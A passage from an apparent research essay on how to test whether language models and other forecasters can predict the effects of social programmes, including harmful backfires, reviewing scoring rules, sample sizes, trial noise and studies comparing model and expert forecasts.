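None of these scores reflects how much worse it is to miss a backfire than to raise a false alarm. Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017), in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, give a medical example in which 20 percent of patients have a cancer that has spread, which is deadly if missed but fairly easy to treat if found. One test catches 95 percent of these patients but gives a false alarm for half of the others. A second catches only 50 percent, with false alarms for 5 percent of the others. Doctors should prefer the first test, but the second gets a better Brier score (0.14 against 0.41, where lower is better) because most patients do not have a cancer that has spread.

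Assel and colleagues recommend a measure called net benefit, which is the number of correct warnings minus the number of false alarms, with each false alarm weighted by how bad it is compared with a miss. If missing a backfire is 19 times as bad as holding up a sound programme, each false alarm counts as 1/19, and the adviser in the example has a net benefit of 30.4 − 192.4/19, or about 20. Its warnings are worth as much as catching 20 backfires with no false alarms. If a miss is only four times as bad, the net benefit is about −18, and the official would do better to ignore the adviser.

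Acting on the adviser's warnings breaks even when a backfire does about 6.3 times as much harm as a false alarm, because the adviser raises about 6.3 false alarms for each correct warning. If a backfire does more than about 101 times as much harm, it would be better to treat every programme as suspect than to rely on the adviser to choose. These figures assume that acting on a warning prevents the backfire. If it works only half the time, the break-even ratio doubles to nearly 13.

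The choice of ratio is a value judgement, and a tester who chose it after seeing the results could pick one that made the adviser look better. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* advises researchers to choose the ratio beforehand with clinical experts and patients, and to report results for a range of ratios, because one won't suit everyone. For a mentoring scheme, testers would consult the agency and some of the teenagers and parents.

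*UtilityBench* (2026) instead uses language models to judge which wrong answers would have the worst consequences. This is practical for a large benchmark, but a government would struggle to defend using it to decide how much harm to teenagers is acceptable.

*Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) gives another option, a score designed for earthquakes that treats harm and its absence differently. A forecaster who states a probability q receives 1 − q every time, plus the logarithm of q (a negative number) if the event happens. A low forecast scores slightly higher when no event occurs but much lower when one does, and forecasters still get the best average score by stating their true beliefs. However, net benefit is easier to explain to an official, and it uses costs that the official can dispute.

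### How many programmes a test needs

If 3.8 percent of programmes backfire, a tester needs about 1,300 programmes to expect 50 backfires. The 15 reviews that Welsh and Rocque used cover decades of research but contain only half as many effects as the tester needs. The tester can collect fewer forecasts by including only a sample of the harmless programmes, but somebody must still have evaluated all 1,300 to find the 50 that did harm.

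Even 50 backfires give only a rough estimate of an adviser's detection rate. If the adviser catches 40 of them, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 67 to 89 percent. If it catches 18 of Welsh and Rocque's 22, the interval runs from about 61 to 93 percent.

Medical researchers recommend larger samples. Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015) recommend at least 100 events, and ideally 200, in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*. That would mean about 2,600 or 5,300 programmes. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) treat such rules as only a starting point in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, because the number needed also depends on how widely the predictions vary and how precise the tester wants the result to be.

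They also show that a small test of calibration can mislead. They simulated 100 tests of a perfectly calibrated model for Covid-19 patients, each with 100 patients and about 43 bad outcomes. Among patients with a predicted risk below 5 percent, the observed risk ranged from about 0 to 30 percent across the tests. A test of that size could not show whether an adviser's predictions of a 3 percent risk are accurate.

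A tester can get more harmful cases by asking about side effects as well as target outcomes. But outcomes from the same study are not independent. In the phone-pouch study, for example, whatever made the schools unusual affected all six outcomes. A test with 300 questions from 50 studies therefore has closer to 50 independent cases than 300.

### Noise in the trials

A tester can only compare forecasts with what trials measured, and trials are often wrong about small effects. *Rigorous Large-Scale Educational RCTs are Often Uninformative* (Lortie-Forgues and Inglis, 2019) covers 141 large randomized trials of school programmes, with 1.2 million students. The average effect was 0.06 SD, but the average confidence interval was 0.30 SD wide. *Experimental education research* (Sims, Anders and colleagues) extends the English part of this data to 2025 and finds no appreciable improvement in precision.

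Only four of the 141 trials found a significant negative effect. If none of the programmes had made any difference, chance would have produced three or four such results, so an adviser that failed to predict those four may not have made a mistake.

Trials also miss real harm. The trials Lortie-Forgues and Inglis collected had, on average, a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.06 SD, whether a benefit or a harm. According to *Low statistical power in biomedical science*, when a study with so little power does find a significant effect, it is more likely to have exaggerated the effect's size or got its direction wrong.

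Even a perfect forecaster would score poorly under these conditions. Suppose 50 of 1,000 programmes do harm, the other 950 have no effect, and trials detect 23 percent of the real harms. The trials would show harm in about 12 of the 50 harmful programmes and, by chance, in about 24 of the 950 harmless ones. That is an overall rate of 3.5 percent, close to the one Welsh and Rocque found. A forecaster who warned about exactly the 50 harmful programmes would appear to catch only a third of the harms, and only 23 percent of the warnings would appear correct.

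If that forecaster gave every programme a probability of either 0 or 100 percent, its Brier score would be 0.062, nearly twice the 0.034 it would get by quoting the base rate. If it gave the best possible probabilities, 23 percent for the harmful programmes and 2.5 percent for the rest, it would score 0.032. No adviser that hadn't seen the results could expect to do better on this test, so failing to beat the base rate by much would be weak evidence that an adviser lacked foresight. A much better score would be suspicious. In this example, a forecaster that wrongly warned about 20 percent of the programmes could expect to catch at most about 44 percent of the reported harms, so an adviser that caught 80 percent with the same share of wrong warnings would probably have seen the results.

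Errors in recording outcomes add more noise. Paleka and colleagues mention an error rate of 1 to 5 percent when software settles forecasting questions by searching the web. If 2 percent of the 962 harmless programmes in the earlier example were recorded as backfires, about a third of the cases marked harmful would be mistakes. With harm this rare, a person should check every such case against the original study.

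When several trials have tested the same idea, as with Scared Straight, the tester can use their pooled result. The tester can also set a minimum precision for trials before looking at their results, though this leaves fewer cases. A third option is to ask for an estimate of the effect's size and a range around it, as Vivalt did, so that a trial result just short of statistical significance still counts as evidence.

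## How well experts and models predict measured effects

Asking an AI adviser to predict the size of an effect also makes it easier to compare with people, because economists and psychologists have collected human forecasts of effect sizes for years.

### The human yardstick

Many of these forecasts come from the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website where researchers invite others to predict a study's results before they are public. The economists DellaVigna and Vivalt, who help run the platform, analysed its first 100 projects in *Forecasting Social Science* (2025). More than 4,700 people had made 53,298 forecasts, and 66 of the projects had results.

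Forecasters overestimated effects on average, but their average forecast was still quite informative, because larger predicted effects tended to go with larger real ones. Academics were slightly more accurate than other people, but expertise in a study's field made no difference, and people who were more confident in their forecasts were less accurate. On this evidence, an official who wants to know whether a job-training scheme will work has no reason to prefer a specialist in job training or to trust a confident answer more.

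*Predicting Experimental Results* (DellaVigna and Pope, 2016) looked more closely at expertise. Nearly 10,000 online workers each did the same task under one of 18 versions of the instructions, which differed in essentially one paragraph. Some offered money, for example, while others compared workers with their peers. DellaVigna and Pope told 208 academic experts how much work people had done under three versions and asked them to predict the amount for the other 15.

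The correlation between the experts' average forecast and the results was 0.77. Individual experts missed by an average of 8 percent of the typical score, while the average forecast missed by 5 percent and was more accurate than 96 percent of the individual experts. Averaging just five experts' forecasts improved accuracy a lot, because their separate errors partly cancelled out. Averaging several language models helps less, since their errors are more alike. Experts who had more citations or had written about the kind of incentive being tested did no better than the rest.

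PhD students did at least as well as the experts. Undergraduates, business students and online workers were worse at predicting how much work people would do, mainly because they misjudged the overall level, but they ranked the 15 versions just as well. The online workers' average forecast had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the results, compared with 0.83 for the experts. Ranking programmes seems to be easier than predicting how well each will work, so most forecasters will do well on a test that scores only the ranking.

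Confidence was a better sign of accuracy in this experiment than on the platform. PhD students, business students and online workers who expected to be accurate did somewhat better at predicting levels. An official therefore can't assume that confidence is an equally good sign of accuracy everywhere. A track record was more useful, since people who predicted one version of the experiment well tended to predict the others well. DellaVigna and Pope combined track record with measures of effort and confidence to pick out a fifth of the undergraduates and PhD students, and this group was 15 percent more accurate than the experts.

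*Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) reports that behavioural scientists systematically overestimate how well their interventions work and how often published psychology findings will hold up when someone repeats the study.

DellaVigna and Vivalt recommend correcting for this by shrinking forecasts and giving more weight to people with good records. For example, if past forecasts averaged 0.20 SD and the results averaged 0.10 SD, one could halve the next forecast. Shrinking makes forecasts more accurate on average but does not help predict harm, because it doesn't turn a predicted benefit into a predicted harm. If a group of experts wrongly predicts that a mentoring scheme will reduce offending, the corrected forecast will still be a reduction, only a smaller one.

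### Two ways to ask a model

Suppose a city wants to know whether a letter telling parents how many school days their child has missed will improve attendance. One way to predict this with a language model is to simulate the parents. The tester writes descriptions of 1,000 imaginary parents, shows the letter to half of them, and asks the model how many days each one's child will miss next term. The difference between the two halves' average answers is the predicted effect. The other way is to give the model the trial plan and ask what effect the letter will have.

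Simulation can show how the letter might affect different kinds of parent. But the answers describe what parents expect to happen, which may differ from what they and their children do. Simulating parents separately also leaves out how other people respond, such as a school that stops phoning families because the letters have gone out. A model asked directly could consider the school's response and earlier trials of similar letters, but it might not.

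### Simulated respondents

A team led by the psychologist Ashwini Ashokkumar published a large test of simulation in *Nature* in 2026. The researchers collected 70 preregistered survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 119,330 participants and 469 measured effects. They had GPT-4 answer as a range of Americans shown the different versions of each experiment, and compared the simulated effects with the measured ones.

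GPT-4's predicted effects were strongly correlated with the measured effects, and GPT-4 was about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of human participants. The correlation remained high for experiments whose results were not public when GPT-4's training data ended, so it is unlikely to be explained by GPT-4 having seen the results in training. But Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, points out in a commentary that the predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones.

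Overestimating effects is a more serious fault than a high correlation suggests. If a programme's true effect is 0.10 SD, forecasts of 0.20 SD and zero are both wrong by 0.10 SD. A forecaster who ranks every programme perfectly but doubles every effect is therefore no closer to the true effects than someone who always predicts zero.

Halving the forecasts would not always correct them, because simulations can also underestimate effects. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* (2026) describes a test in which gpt-4o-mini predicted how often a typical user would click on different versions of news headlines. The simulated effects were only 39 percent as large as the real ones, and halving them would have reduced them to about a fifth of the real size. The two tests used different models and measured different things, so it isn't clear why one simulation overestimated effects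 and the other underestimated them. Without real results from similar programmes, a tester would not know which correction to apply.

Ashokkumar's team also tested GPT-4 on 606 effects from 15 megastudies, which are large experiments that compare many interventions at once. Its predictions correlated less strongly with the measured effects than they had in the survey experiments, but about as well as pooled expert forecasts did. Bickley notes that combining the model's predictions with human ones was more accurate than using either alone, and that the model was somewhat more accurate for white and Republican Americans than for others. The 70 main experiments measured survey answers rather than the changes in behaviour that a social programme usually has to produce.

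*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) examines a common way of checking simulations when nobody has run the real trial, which is to see whether the simulated answers look like those of real people. This may not be enough. Suppose real parents' support for a policy averages 50 points if they don't get a letter and 52 if they do, so the letter's effect is 2 points. A simulation that gives 49 and 54 is close to both averages, but its effect of 5 points is more than double the real one. A simulation that gives 40 and 42 looks much less realistic but gets the effect right.

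Li and Ji used an experiment that tested 11 psychological interventions on climate change with 59,508 people in 62 countries. It measured beliefs, support for climate policies and actions. Three small language models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) each produced answers for every participant from that person's profile. On a scale of 0 to 100, their answers differed from the real ones by 24 to 26 points on average. Two ordinary regression models, fitted to human data, were only slightly more accurate, with average errors of 23 to 24 points. But the language models' estimates of the interventions' effects were off by about 9 points, twice the error of the regressions.

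Making the simulated answers more realistic could make the estimated effects less accurate. When Li and Ji gave three models real answers from similar people as examples, all three produced answers closer to the real ones, but the error in the estimated effects increased in eight of nine comparisons. For actions, Claude 3 Haiku's error rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. The estimates improved in eight of nine comparisons when the models instead reasoned through a theory of environmental behaviour, but a tester who checked only for realism would not reliably have chosen that method. Two more experiments, with 20,785 people in total, also showed no consistent link between realistic answers and accurate estimates of effects.

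The errors were largest for actions. Belief in climate change was only weakly correlated with action among the real participants (0.11), but the correlation was 0.39 in GPT-4o-mini's simulated answers and reached 0.75 with one way of prompting. The model's predictions of what people would do seem to be based partly on its predictions of what they would think. When Li and Ji rewrote three of the interventions to reverse their persuasive force, the predicted effects on attitudes generally fell, as they should have, but the predicted effects on action followed no clear pattern.

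A simulation with this weakness could easily miss a backfire. After the California prison visits, for example, the teenagers' attitudes looked better but more of them were arrested. A model that infers behaviour from attitudes would have predicted fewer arrests. Li and Ji tested only small, older models. Larger ones may predict behaviour better, but realistic answers alone would not be evidence that they do.

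Some researchers build "digital twins", which are meant to answer as a particular person would. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) describes a new study that found such twins do not yet reproduce the views of the people they imitate. This limitation would matter more to an official who wants to know which families a programme will hurt than to one who needs only an average effect.

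A language model may also substitute for much more data on some outcomes than on others. In *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?*, Gao, Han and Liang (2026) measured how many real people's records a conventional machine-learning program would need to predict as well as a language model. They gave models the age, education, occupation and other details of Americans in a long-running household survey. The conventional program needed about 600 records to match the language model in predicting whether someone owned a home, but only about 20 in predicting hourly wages.

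These predictions were about people's circumstances, not the effects of a programme. But job-training schemes usually aim to raise wages, and a city with records on a few hundred local workers could apparently predict their wages better from those records than from a model's general knowledge.

### Early tests of direct forecasts

The first results from asking models directly were mixed. In *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) had models forecast the findings of a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts correlated at 0.89 with the results, compared with 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 human experts and 0.07 for the older GPT-3.5. All the effects came from one experiment, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well GPT-4 would do on other subjects.

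*Simulating Public Opinion* describes a broader test with 319 published field experiments, which take place in everyday settings such as workplaces and schools. The researchers had GPT-4 choose the real findings from a set that also contained invented ones. It was right about 78 percent of the time, but did worse on studies about gender and on those from outside the West. Recognising a finding is easier than estimating an effect. GPT-4's training data also probably included descriptions of many of these experiments, some of which were more than twenty years old.

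In *Leveraging LLMs for Predictive Insights in Food Policy and Behavioral Interventions*, Kaiser, Lohmann and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on studies of attempts to change what people eat or throw away. Their data contained more than 200 effects from 74 articles, and they held back some of these effects for testing. The two best versions of the model predicted the direction of the held-back effects correctly 79 percent of the time. Two versions trained with wordier prompts were correct only 37 and 23 percent of the time.

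Kaiser and colleagues then tested the models on 12 unpublished experiments. The best model predicted the direction of the effect correctly in an average of 6.6 of the 12, or 55 percent, whereas always giving the most common answer would have been right in six. Leakage may have helped the model on the published studies, but the new experiments also differed from the old ones. Two of them involved paying people, which was rare in the training data, and the predicted sizes were much more accurate when Kaiser and colleagues excluded those two. With only 12 experiments, and two of them excluded after the results were known, the test can't show whether the model had learned anything that would help with a new policy.

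### Vivalt's test on new trials

Vivalt tested much newer models on many more unpublished results. She started with the registered plans for 39 studies, 37 of which assigned people to groups at random. Claude Opus 5 wrote forecasting questions from the plans alone, and GPT-6 Astra checked them. One question was how many percentage points certain pricing arrangements would add to the chance that a visitor bought something from a shop.

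When the results came out, a separate step extracted the numbers from each paper and matched them to the questions. Of the 14,103 questions, 5,307 had a matching result, and Vivalt could convert 3,171 of those results into SDs. She then removed questions that were not about a treatment effect or were matched too loosely, which left 1,459 questions from 36 papers.

Six models forecast the effects without web access, giving an average for each effect and a set of percentiles to show the forecast's uncertainty. Vivalt scored each model only on papers that first appeared after that model's knowledge cutoff. GPT-6 Astra's cutoff was the end of April 2026, so its results cover 862 questions from 21 papers.

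GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053 SD, compared with 0.082 SD for always predicting the average effect in the other papers. Its mean error was larger, at 0.098 SD, because a few forecasts were far off. Vivalt's main measure was the mean squared error, which penalises large errors heavily. She averaged the squared errors within each paper before averaging across papers. Otherwise two papers, on newspaper subscriptions in Brazil and admissions to nursing homes, would have dominated GPT-6 Astra's score, because they supplied 594 of its 862 questions.

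The table shows the mean squared error for papers that appeared from May 2026 onwards, where all six models answered the same questions.

| Forecaster | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.023 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.023 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.023 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.024 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.030 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.035 |
| Always zero | 0.040 |

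GPT-6 Astra's error was 47 percent lower than the error from always predicting zero, and 39 percent lower than the error from predicting the average of the other papers. Part of the remaining error comes from chance differences between the trials' results and the true effects. Vivalt could subtract this noise for 538 of the questions. On those questions, GPT-6 Astra's error was 0.015, compared with 0.032 for predicting the average of the other papers and 0.038 for always predicting zero.

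GPT-5.1 is clearly the weakest of the six, but the differences among the other five are too small to rank them. When Vivalt sent Claude Fable 5 the same requests again, on a larger set of papers, its error changed from 0.032 to 0.030, which is more than the difference between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.6.

Direct forecasts also exaggerated effects much less than Ashokkumar's simulated respondents did. When one of GPT-6 Astra's forecasts was 0.10 SD higher than another, the measured effect was on average about 0.086 SD higher. If the model had forecast double the measured size of every effect, that difference would have been 0.05 SD.

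The models' ranges were fairly reliable too. Vivalt asked each model for a range that should contain the result 80 percent of the time. For five of the six models, the ranges contained it between 74.7 and 82.9 percent of the time, and none of these shares was significantly different from 80. GPT-5.1's ranges contained it only 65.3 percent of the time. The models' errors tended to be larger when their ranges were wider, so the width of a range was a useful guide to which effects were hard to predict. The human forecasters on the prediction platform showed the opposite pattern.

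### How far the result extends

Both simple benchmarks in the table are easy to beat. One is the average effect in the other papers, which could mean using a result about nursing homes to predict the effect of a tutoring programme. A better benchmark would be the average effect in earlier trials of the same kind of programme.

Vivalt approximated this with an older collection of studies on 20 kinds of development programme. She predicted each study's effect from the other studies of the same kind of programme, and rescaled the effects to match the size of those in her new sample. The mean squared error was 0.035, compared with 0.021 for GPT-6 Astra, but the difference could have arisen by chance (p = 0.12), and the two errors come from different sets of studies. It is therefore uncertain whether a model can predict better than a careful average of past trials where such trials exist. A model's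 forecast could be more useful for the many new programmes that have no close predecessors.

The 36 papers may also have been unusually easy to predict. Vivalt chose studies with detailed plans, and models tended to do better when the plan was longer, although this varied between models and sources. Forecasts based on a short proposal from a ministry might be worse. About nine in ten of the original questions dropped out, many because the paper did not report a matching result. Researchers may be less likely to report outcomes that surprised or disappointed them.

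Some plans included findings from a pilot, a small trial before the main study. For example, the plan for the nursing-home study reported racial differences of 15, 11 and 20 percentage points in how homes had responded to enquiries. But these hints do not explain GPT-6 Astra's advantage. When papers with pilot findings were excluded, its error was 0.023, while using the average of the other papers as the prediction gave an error of 0.038.

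Only some of the papers concern programmes like those in Welsh and Rocque's review. These include trials of tutoring, help for job seekers and savings schemes in Kenya, while other papers cover experiments on property-tax appeals and opinions about breaking up large companies. None of the titles mentions crime prevention. A model's accuracy in predicting shoppers' responses to prices is weak evidence of how well it would predict teenagers' responses to a prison visit.

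Vivalt did not have people answer the questions she gave the models, so her test doesn't show that models are better than human experts at predicting treatment effects. Ashokkumar's team and Lippert and colleagues did compare the two directly and found that GPT-4 predicted about as well as groups of people, though current models are far more capable than GPT-4.

AI models have become much better at forecasting world events. The older models that Spiro tested had Brier scores about twice as high as those of Metaculus's human forecasters (lower is better). Vivalt cites a July 2026 report by the Forecasting Research Institute that models had likely matched superforecasters, people with exceptionally good forecasting records, on ForecastBench, a test that uses questions about future events. But this skill may not carry over fully to predicting treatment effects, because an election result can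 be observed directly, while a treatment effect also depends on what would have happened without the programme.

### Whether small errors mean that a model can foresee harm

Few of the effects in Vivalt's sample were harmful, and the models rarely predicted harm. She did not score the harmful effects separately, so her results don't show how often the models predicted harm when it occurred.

An adviser can have a low average error and still miss every harmful programme. Suppose that 4 of 100 programmes worsen their target outcome by 0.10 SD, and that an adviser predicts an improvement of 0.05 SD for each of them. Each forecast is off by 0.15 SD, a squared error of 0.0225. Together, the four errors add only 0.0009 to the mean squared error across all 100 programmes, about 4 percent of GPT-6 Astra's total. Underestimating a single large benefit by 0.5 SD would add nearly three times as much.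 A developer trying to reduce an adviser's mean squared error would therefore have little reason to work on the harmful cases.

Harms are also often about as small as the models' typical errors. In the phone-pouch study, disciplinary incidents rose by 0.059 SD. An adviser that predicted no change would have been wrong by barely more than GPT-6 Astra's median error, but would have missed the only clear harm among the main outcomes. An error of that size matters little when a programme's benefit is 0.40 SD, but it can cause an adviser to miss a harm when the true effect is close to zero.

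The ranges could be more useful than the average forecasts, because an adviser might predict a benefit and still put the low end of its range below zero. In a well-calibrated 80 percent range, one result in ten should be worse than the low end and one in ten better than the high end. Vivalt's coverage figures combine both kinds of miss. If all of a model's misses were on the harmful side, its ranges could still contain 80 percent of the results, but results would be worse than the low end twice as often as forecast.

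Vivalt examined how the choice of promising interventions would change if effects were ranked by their 90th percentile instead of their average. The change would replace between 21 and 40 percent of the effects in the top tenth. An official looking for dangerous programmes would need the equivalent result for the 10th percentile.

Kaiser and colleagues measured whether models predicted the right direction of an effect, which is different from detecting harm. "Negative" was the most common answer in their new experiments, but a negative effect can be good, such as a reduction in food waste. To measure how well a model detects harm, a tester has to mark which direction is harmful for each outcome, then count how many of the harmful results the model predicted.

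Ashokkumar's team came closer to testing for harm when they examined whether GPT-4 could identify social media posts likely to make people less willing to be vaccinated against Covid-19. Bickley warns that someone could use a model this way to pick the most damaging message from a set. However, ranking anti-vaccination messages is easier than noticing that a well-meant vaccination campaign will put people off.

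Vivalt's forecasts and results are in a replication package, so another researcher could carry out the missing analysis. For each harmful effect, the researcher would check whether the model's average forecast was below zero and, if not, whether the low end of its range was. The researcher should also count the forecasts of harm that proved wrong, since an adviser that gives very wide ranges would include some harm in nearly every forecast. The findings would be rough, because the few harmful effects come from at most 36 papers and several may come from the same one.

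## How well models predict side effects and counter-intuitive results

Vivalt's results don't show whether models can foresee harm. Another approach is to ask models which way published results went, including results that defied expectations. Yanjie He (2026) did this in *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* with 40 findings from economics and social science. Twenty-one were counter-intuitive, meaning that an informed layperson would have expected a different result. For example, violent crime falls when violent films open in cinemas, apparently because some people who might have committed it are watching the film.

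GPT-5.2, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, all since superseded, answered each question ten times under each of five prompts, for a total of 8,000 answers. The models were right 79.6 percent of the time, compared with 63 to 65 percent for three people with backgrounds in economics, statistics and medicine.

That average is misleading because it combines two question formats. The models got 98.7 percent of the 14 yes-or-no questions right, but the correct answer was always "no", so a model that always answered "no" would have scored 100 percent. The other 26 questions were harder. They asked whether an outcome would increase, decrease or show no significant change, and the models got 69.3 percent right. Only eight of these 26 concerned counter-intuitive findings.

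| Model | All 26 harder questions | The 8 counter-intuitive ones |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 94.3% | 94.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.6% | 73.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.7% | 64.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 51.7% | 43.2% |

Across all models and prompts, accuracy was 69 percent on the counter-intuitive questions and 68.2 percent on the obvious ones. Only GPT-4.1 did worse on the counter-intuitive questions than on the harder questions as a whole. Yanjie He nevertheless concludes that models fail when a finding contradicts intuition.

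A difference did appear when the prompt told models to reason step by step. Accuracy rose by 26.7 points on the obvious questions, to at least 96 percent, but by only 13.8 points on the counter-intuitive ones, to 83.8 percent. This is the best evidence for the conclusion, but it comes from only eight questions, two of which were much harder than the rest. Models were right only 39 percent of the time about fines for late daycare pickup and 38 percent about laws that let people carry concealed handguns. They averaged about 79 percent on the other six, better than on the obvious questions.

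Accuracy also varied far more from case to case than between models or prompts. Intuitiveness does not explain this variation, because the statistical analysis had already accounted for intuitiveness separately, but the paper treats the variation as a sign that intuitiveness matters most.

### Why fines made parents later

In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied ten private daycare centres in Haifa, Israel, in 1998. Parents had to collect their children by four o'clock, but their contract did not specify what would happen if they were late. In practice, a teacher waited with the child. After counting late pickups for four weeks, the researchers introduced a fine at six centres chosen at random. Parents who were at least ten minutes late paid 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child. Twelve weeks later, the centres dropped the fine.

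| Late pickups per centre per week | Before the fine | During the fine | After it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations. One is that the fine gave parents information. Before it, they didn't know how a centre would react to repeated lateness, and some may have feared that it would expel their child. From the fine, they could infer that the worst penalty was a small payment. The other is that parents had seen the teacher's patience as a kindness they should not abuse. Once they were charged for it, they felt free to use it as much as they liked.

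The data could not show which explanation was right. The information explanation accounts more simply for what happened after the fine ended, because parents who had learned that a centre was lenient would not forget it. The other explanation needs an extra assumption, that people go on treating something as a commodity even when its price falls to zero.

Gneezy and Rustichini (2005) ran a similar trial at ten centres in *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, and the fine again made parents arrive later. Lateness increased most among families that had often been late before. To foresee such a result, an adviser would have to ask what already makes people comply and whether the new rule might weaken it. That information is missing from a plan that reads only "introduce a fine for late pickup".

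### A question that reverses the answer

The models' low score on the daycare case may reflect the wording of the question more than their understanding of fines. The prompts asked what would have happened to late pickups if the centres had not introduced the fine. Because the fine increased lateness, the correct answer was "decrease". A model that misread the question as asking about the fine's effect could therefore answer incorrectly despite knowing the result, or correctly despite believing that the fine reduced lateness.

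| What the model believes | Does it reverse the effect, as the question requires? | Its answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fine increased lateness | Yes | Decrease | Right |
| The fine increased lateness | No | Increase | Wrong |
| The fine reduced lateness | Yes | Increase | Wrong |
| The fine reduced lateness | No | Decrease | Right |

A careful reader might also have answered "no significant change", because lateness hardly changed at the centres without a fine. That answer was wrong for this question and for all 25 of the other harder questions.

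Confusion over the wording would explain why models missed nearly a third of the obvious questions, including some about well-known benefits, such as those of smaller school classes. It would also explain why step-by-step reasoning helped so much. When the right answer was "increase", 72 percent of the models' wrong answers were "decrease". The paper attributes this to mistaken intuitions about cause and effect, but forgetting to reverse the answer would produce the same pattern. A tester could separate the two explanations by also asking the models what each policy did. The averages also include results from a prompt that cited analysts who thought the policy had made no difference, which pushed models towards a wrong answer on the harder questions.

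Even with better wording, these questions could not measure foresight, because Yanjie He chose findings prominent enough to be in the models' training data. GPT-5.2's score of 94.5 percent shows that it could use surprising results it had probably read about. Models did no better on heavily cited studies than on less cited ones, from which Yanjie He infers that they were not simply recalling answers. But all 40 studies were well known, so the models may have learned the less cited ones almost as well.

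### Applying a finding where it no longer holds

The daycare result may depend on the small fine and the vague contract. Gneezy and Rustichini mention that many American centres charge large fees that rise with the length of the delay, and that few parents there seem to pick up their children late. An adviser that relied too heavily on the Haifa result might wrongly warn such a centre that its fees would backfire.

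*EconCausal* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models make this kind of mistake. They used language models to extract 10,490 findings from papers in leading economics and finance journals, then identified 415 pairs of studies of comparable questions in different settings. In one pair, the model is told that higher subsidies led more people in a Chinese province to take up insurance, and must predict what higher subsidies did on an American insurance exchange. It can answer that the effect was positive, negative, not significant or mixed.

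The two studies agreed in 291 pairs and disagreed in 124. The table gives the average accuracy of 19 models.

| What the model read | Studies agree | Studies disagree |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the new setting | 83.3% | 55.8% |
| The same, plus an unrelated finding | 79.4% | 51.8% |
| The same, plus the related finding | 87.7% | 44.3% |

When the studies disagreed, the models repeated the earlier result 44 percent of the time, about as often as they gave the right answer. Some of this is unavoidable, since anyone who gives weight to an earlier finding will do worse on cases selected because that finding was misleading. Always copying the earlier result would be right for 70 percent of all the pairs, but for none of those where the studies disagreed.

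The results for all 415 pairs are therefore more informative. Average accuracy was 75.1 percent without the related finding and 74.8 percent with it, so the finding did not improve predictions, although it should have. This may be partly because any extra text interferes with the models' predictions, since an unrelated finding lowered accuracy by about four points.

Some disagreements between studies don't reflect a real difference between places. The studies found opposite effects in only 50 of the 124 pairs. In the other 74, at least one study found a mixed effect or no significant effect, which can happen just because a study was small. But the related finding lowered accuracy more where the effects were opposite, by 17.3 points on those 50 pairs.

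When the studies disagreed, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 80.6 percent of the time, compared with 66.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 47.6 percent for GPT-5.2. Gemini may have remembered some of the answers, since in a separate test on 68 findings it gave the title, an author and the journal of the original paper 78 percent of the time. But Lee and colleagues found no consistent link between recognising a paper and correctly predicting its result.

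The models were also tested on 101 pairs in which the study to be predicted came out after August 2025. Gemini's accuracy was 82.2 percent, down from 90.6 percent on the main set. The average for all 19 models fell less, from 74.8 to 72.2 percent. Remembering published results therefore probably doesn't explain most of the models' success, but these figures include both pairs of studies that agree and pairs that don't.

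People may find the task hard too. Three economists each answered ten of the paired questions. When the studies disagreed, the economists were right 47.2 percent of the time, compared with 36.3 percent for commercial models on the same questions. The sample is too small to show whether the economists or the models are better.

The models rarely predicted null results, which is a more serious weakness for social programmes. When a study had found no significant effect, the models predicted this only 19 percent of the time, on average across the benchmark's tasks. Such findings were rare in the benchmark but made up 61 percent of the effects in Welsh and Rocque's review of crime prevention. An adviser with the same weakness would predict a clear benefit or harm for most programmes that have no clear effect.

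Giving the models longer descriptions of both settings raised accuracy by only 0.7 points. In a smaller test, having them reason longer made little difference on the paired questions. An official can at least ask the adviser for a forecast before showing it an earlier trial, then ask for another afterwards. If the forecast changes, the adviser should explain which features of the two places make the earlier result relevant. For a daycare fine, these would include the size of the fine and what the contract already says about lateness.

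### Errors that favour government intervention

In *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, the same team (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) examined whether models' errors have a political slant. They asked four language models what a supporter of government intervention and a supporter of free markets would each expect for every finding in the collection. The two expectations differed for 1,056 findings. For example, the market supporter expects a higher minimum wage to reduce hiring, while the intervention supporter expects employment not to fall. The published result matched one of the two expectations for 878 of these findings.

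The 20 models tested were right 70.3 percent of the time when the result matched the intervention view and 59.8 percent when it matched the market view. The gap was about 20 points in healthcare and 15 in welfare, but only 1 in trade. It was still 9.5 points when Lee and colleagues compared findings on similar topics that a model had rated as equally difficult. Seventeen models did better on the intervention side. The other three, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, did slightly better on the market side. They were among the newest models tested, so the slant may be shrinking in newer models.

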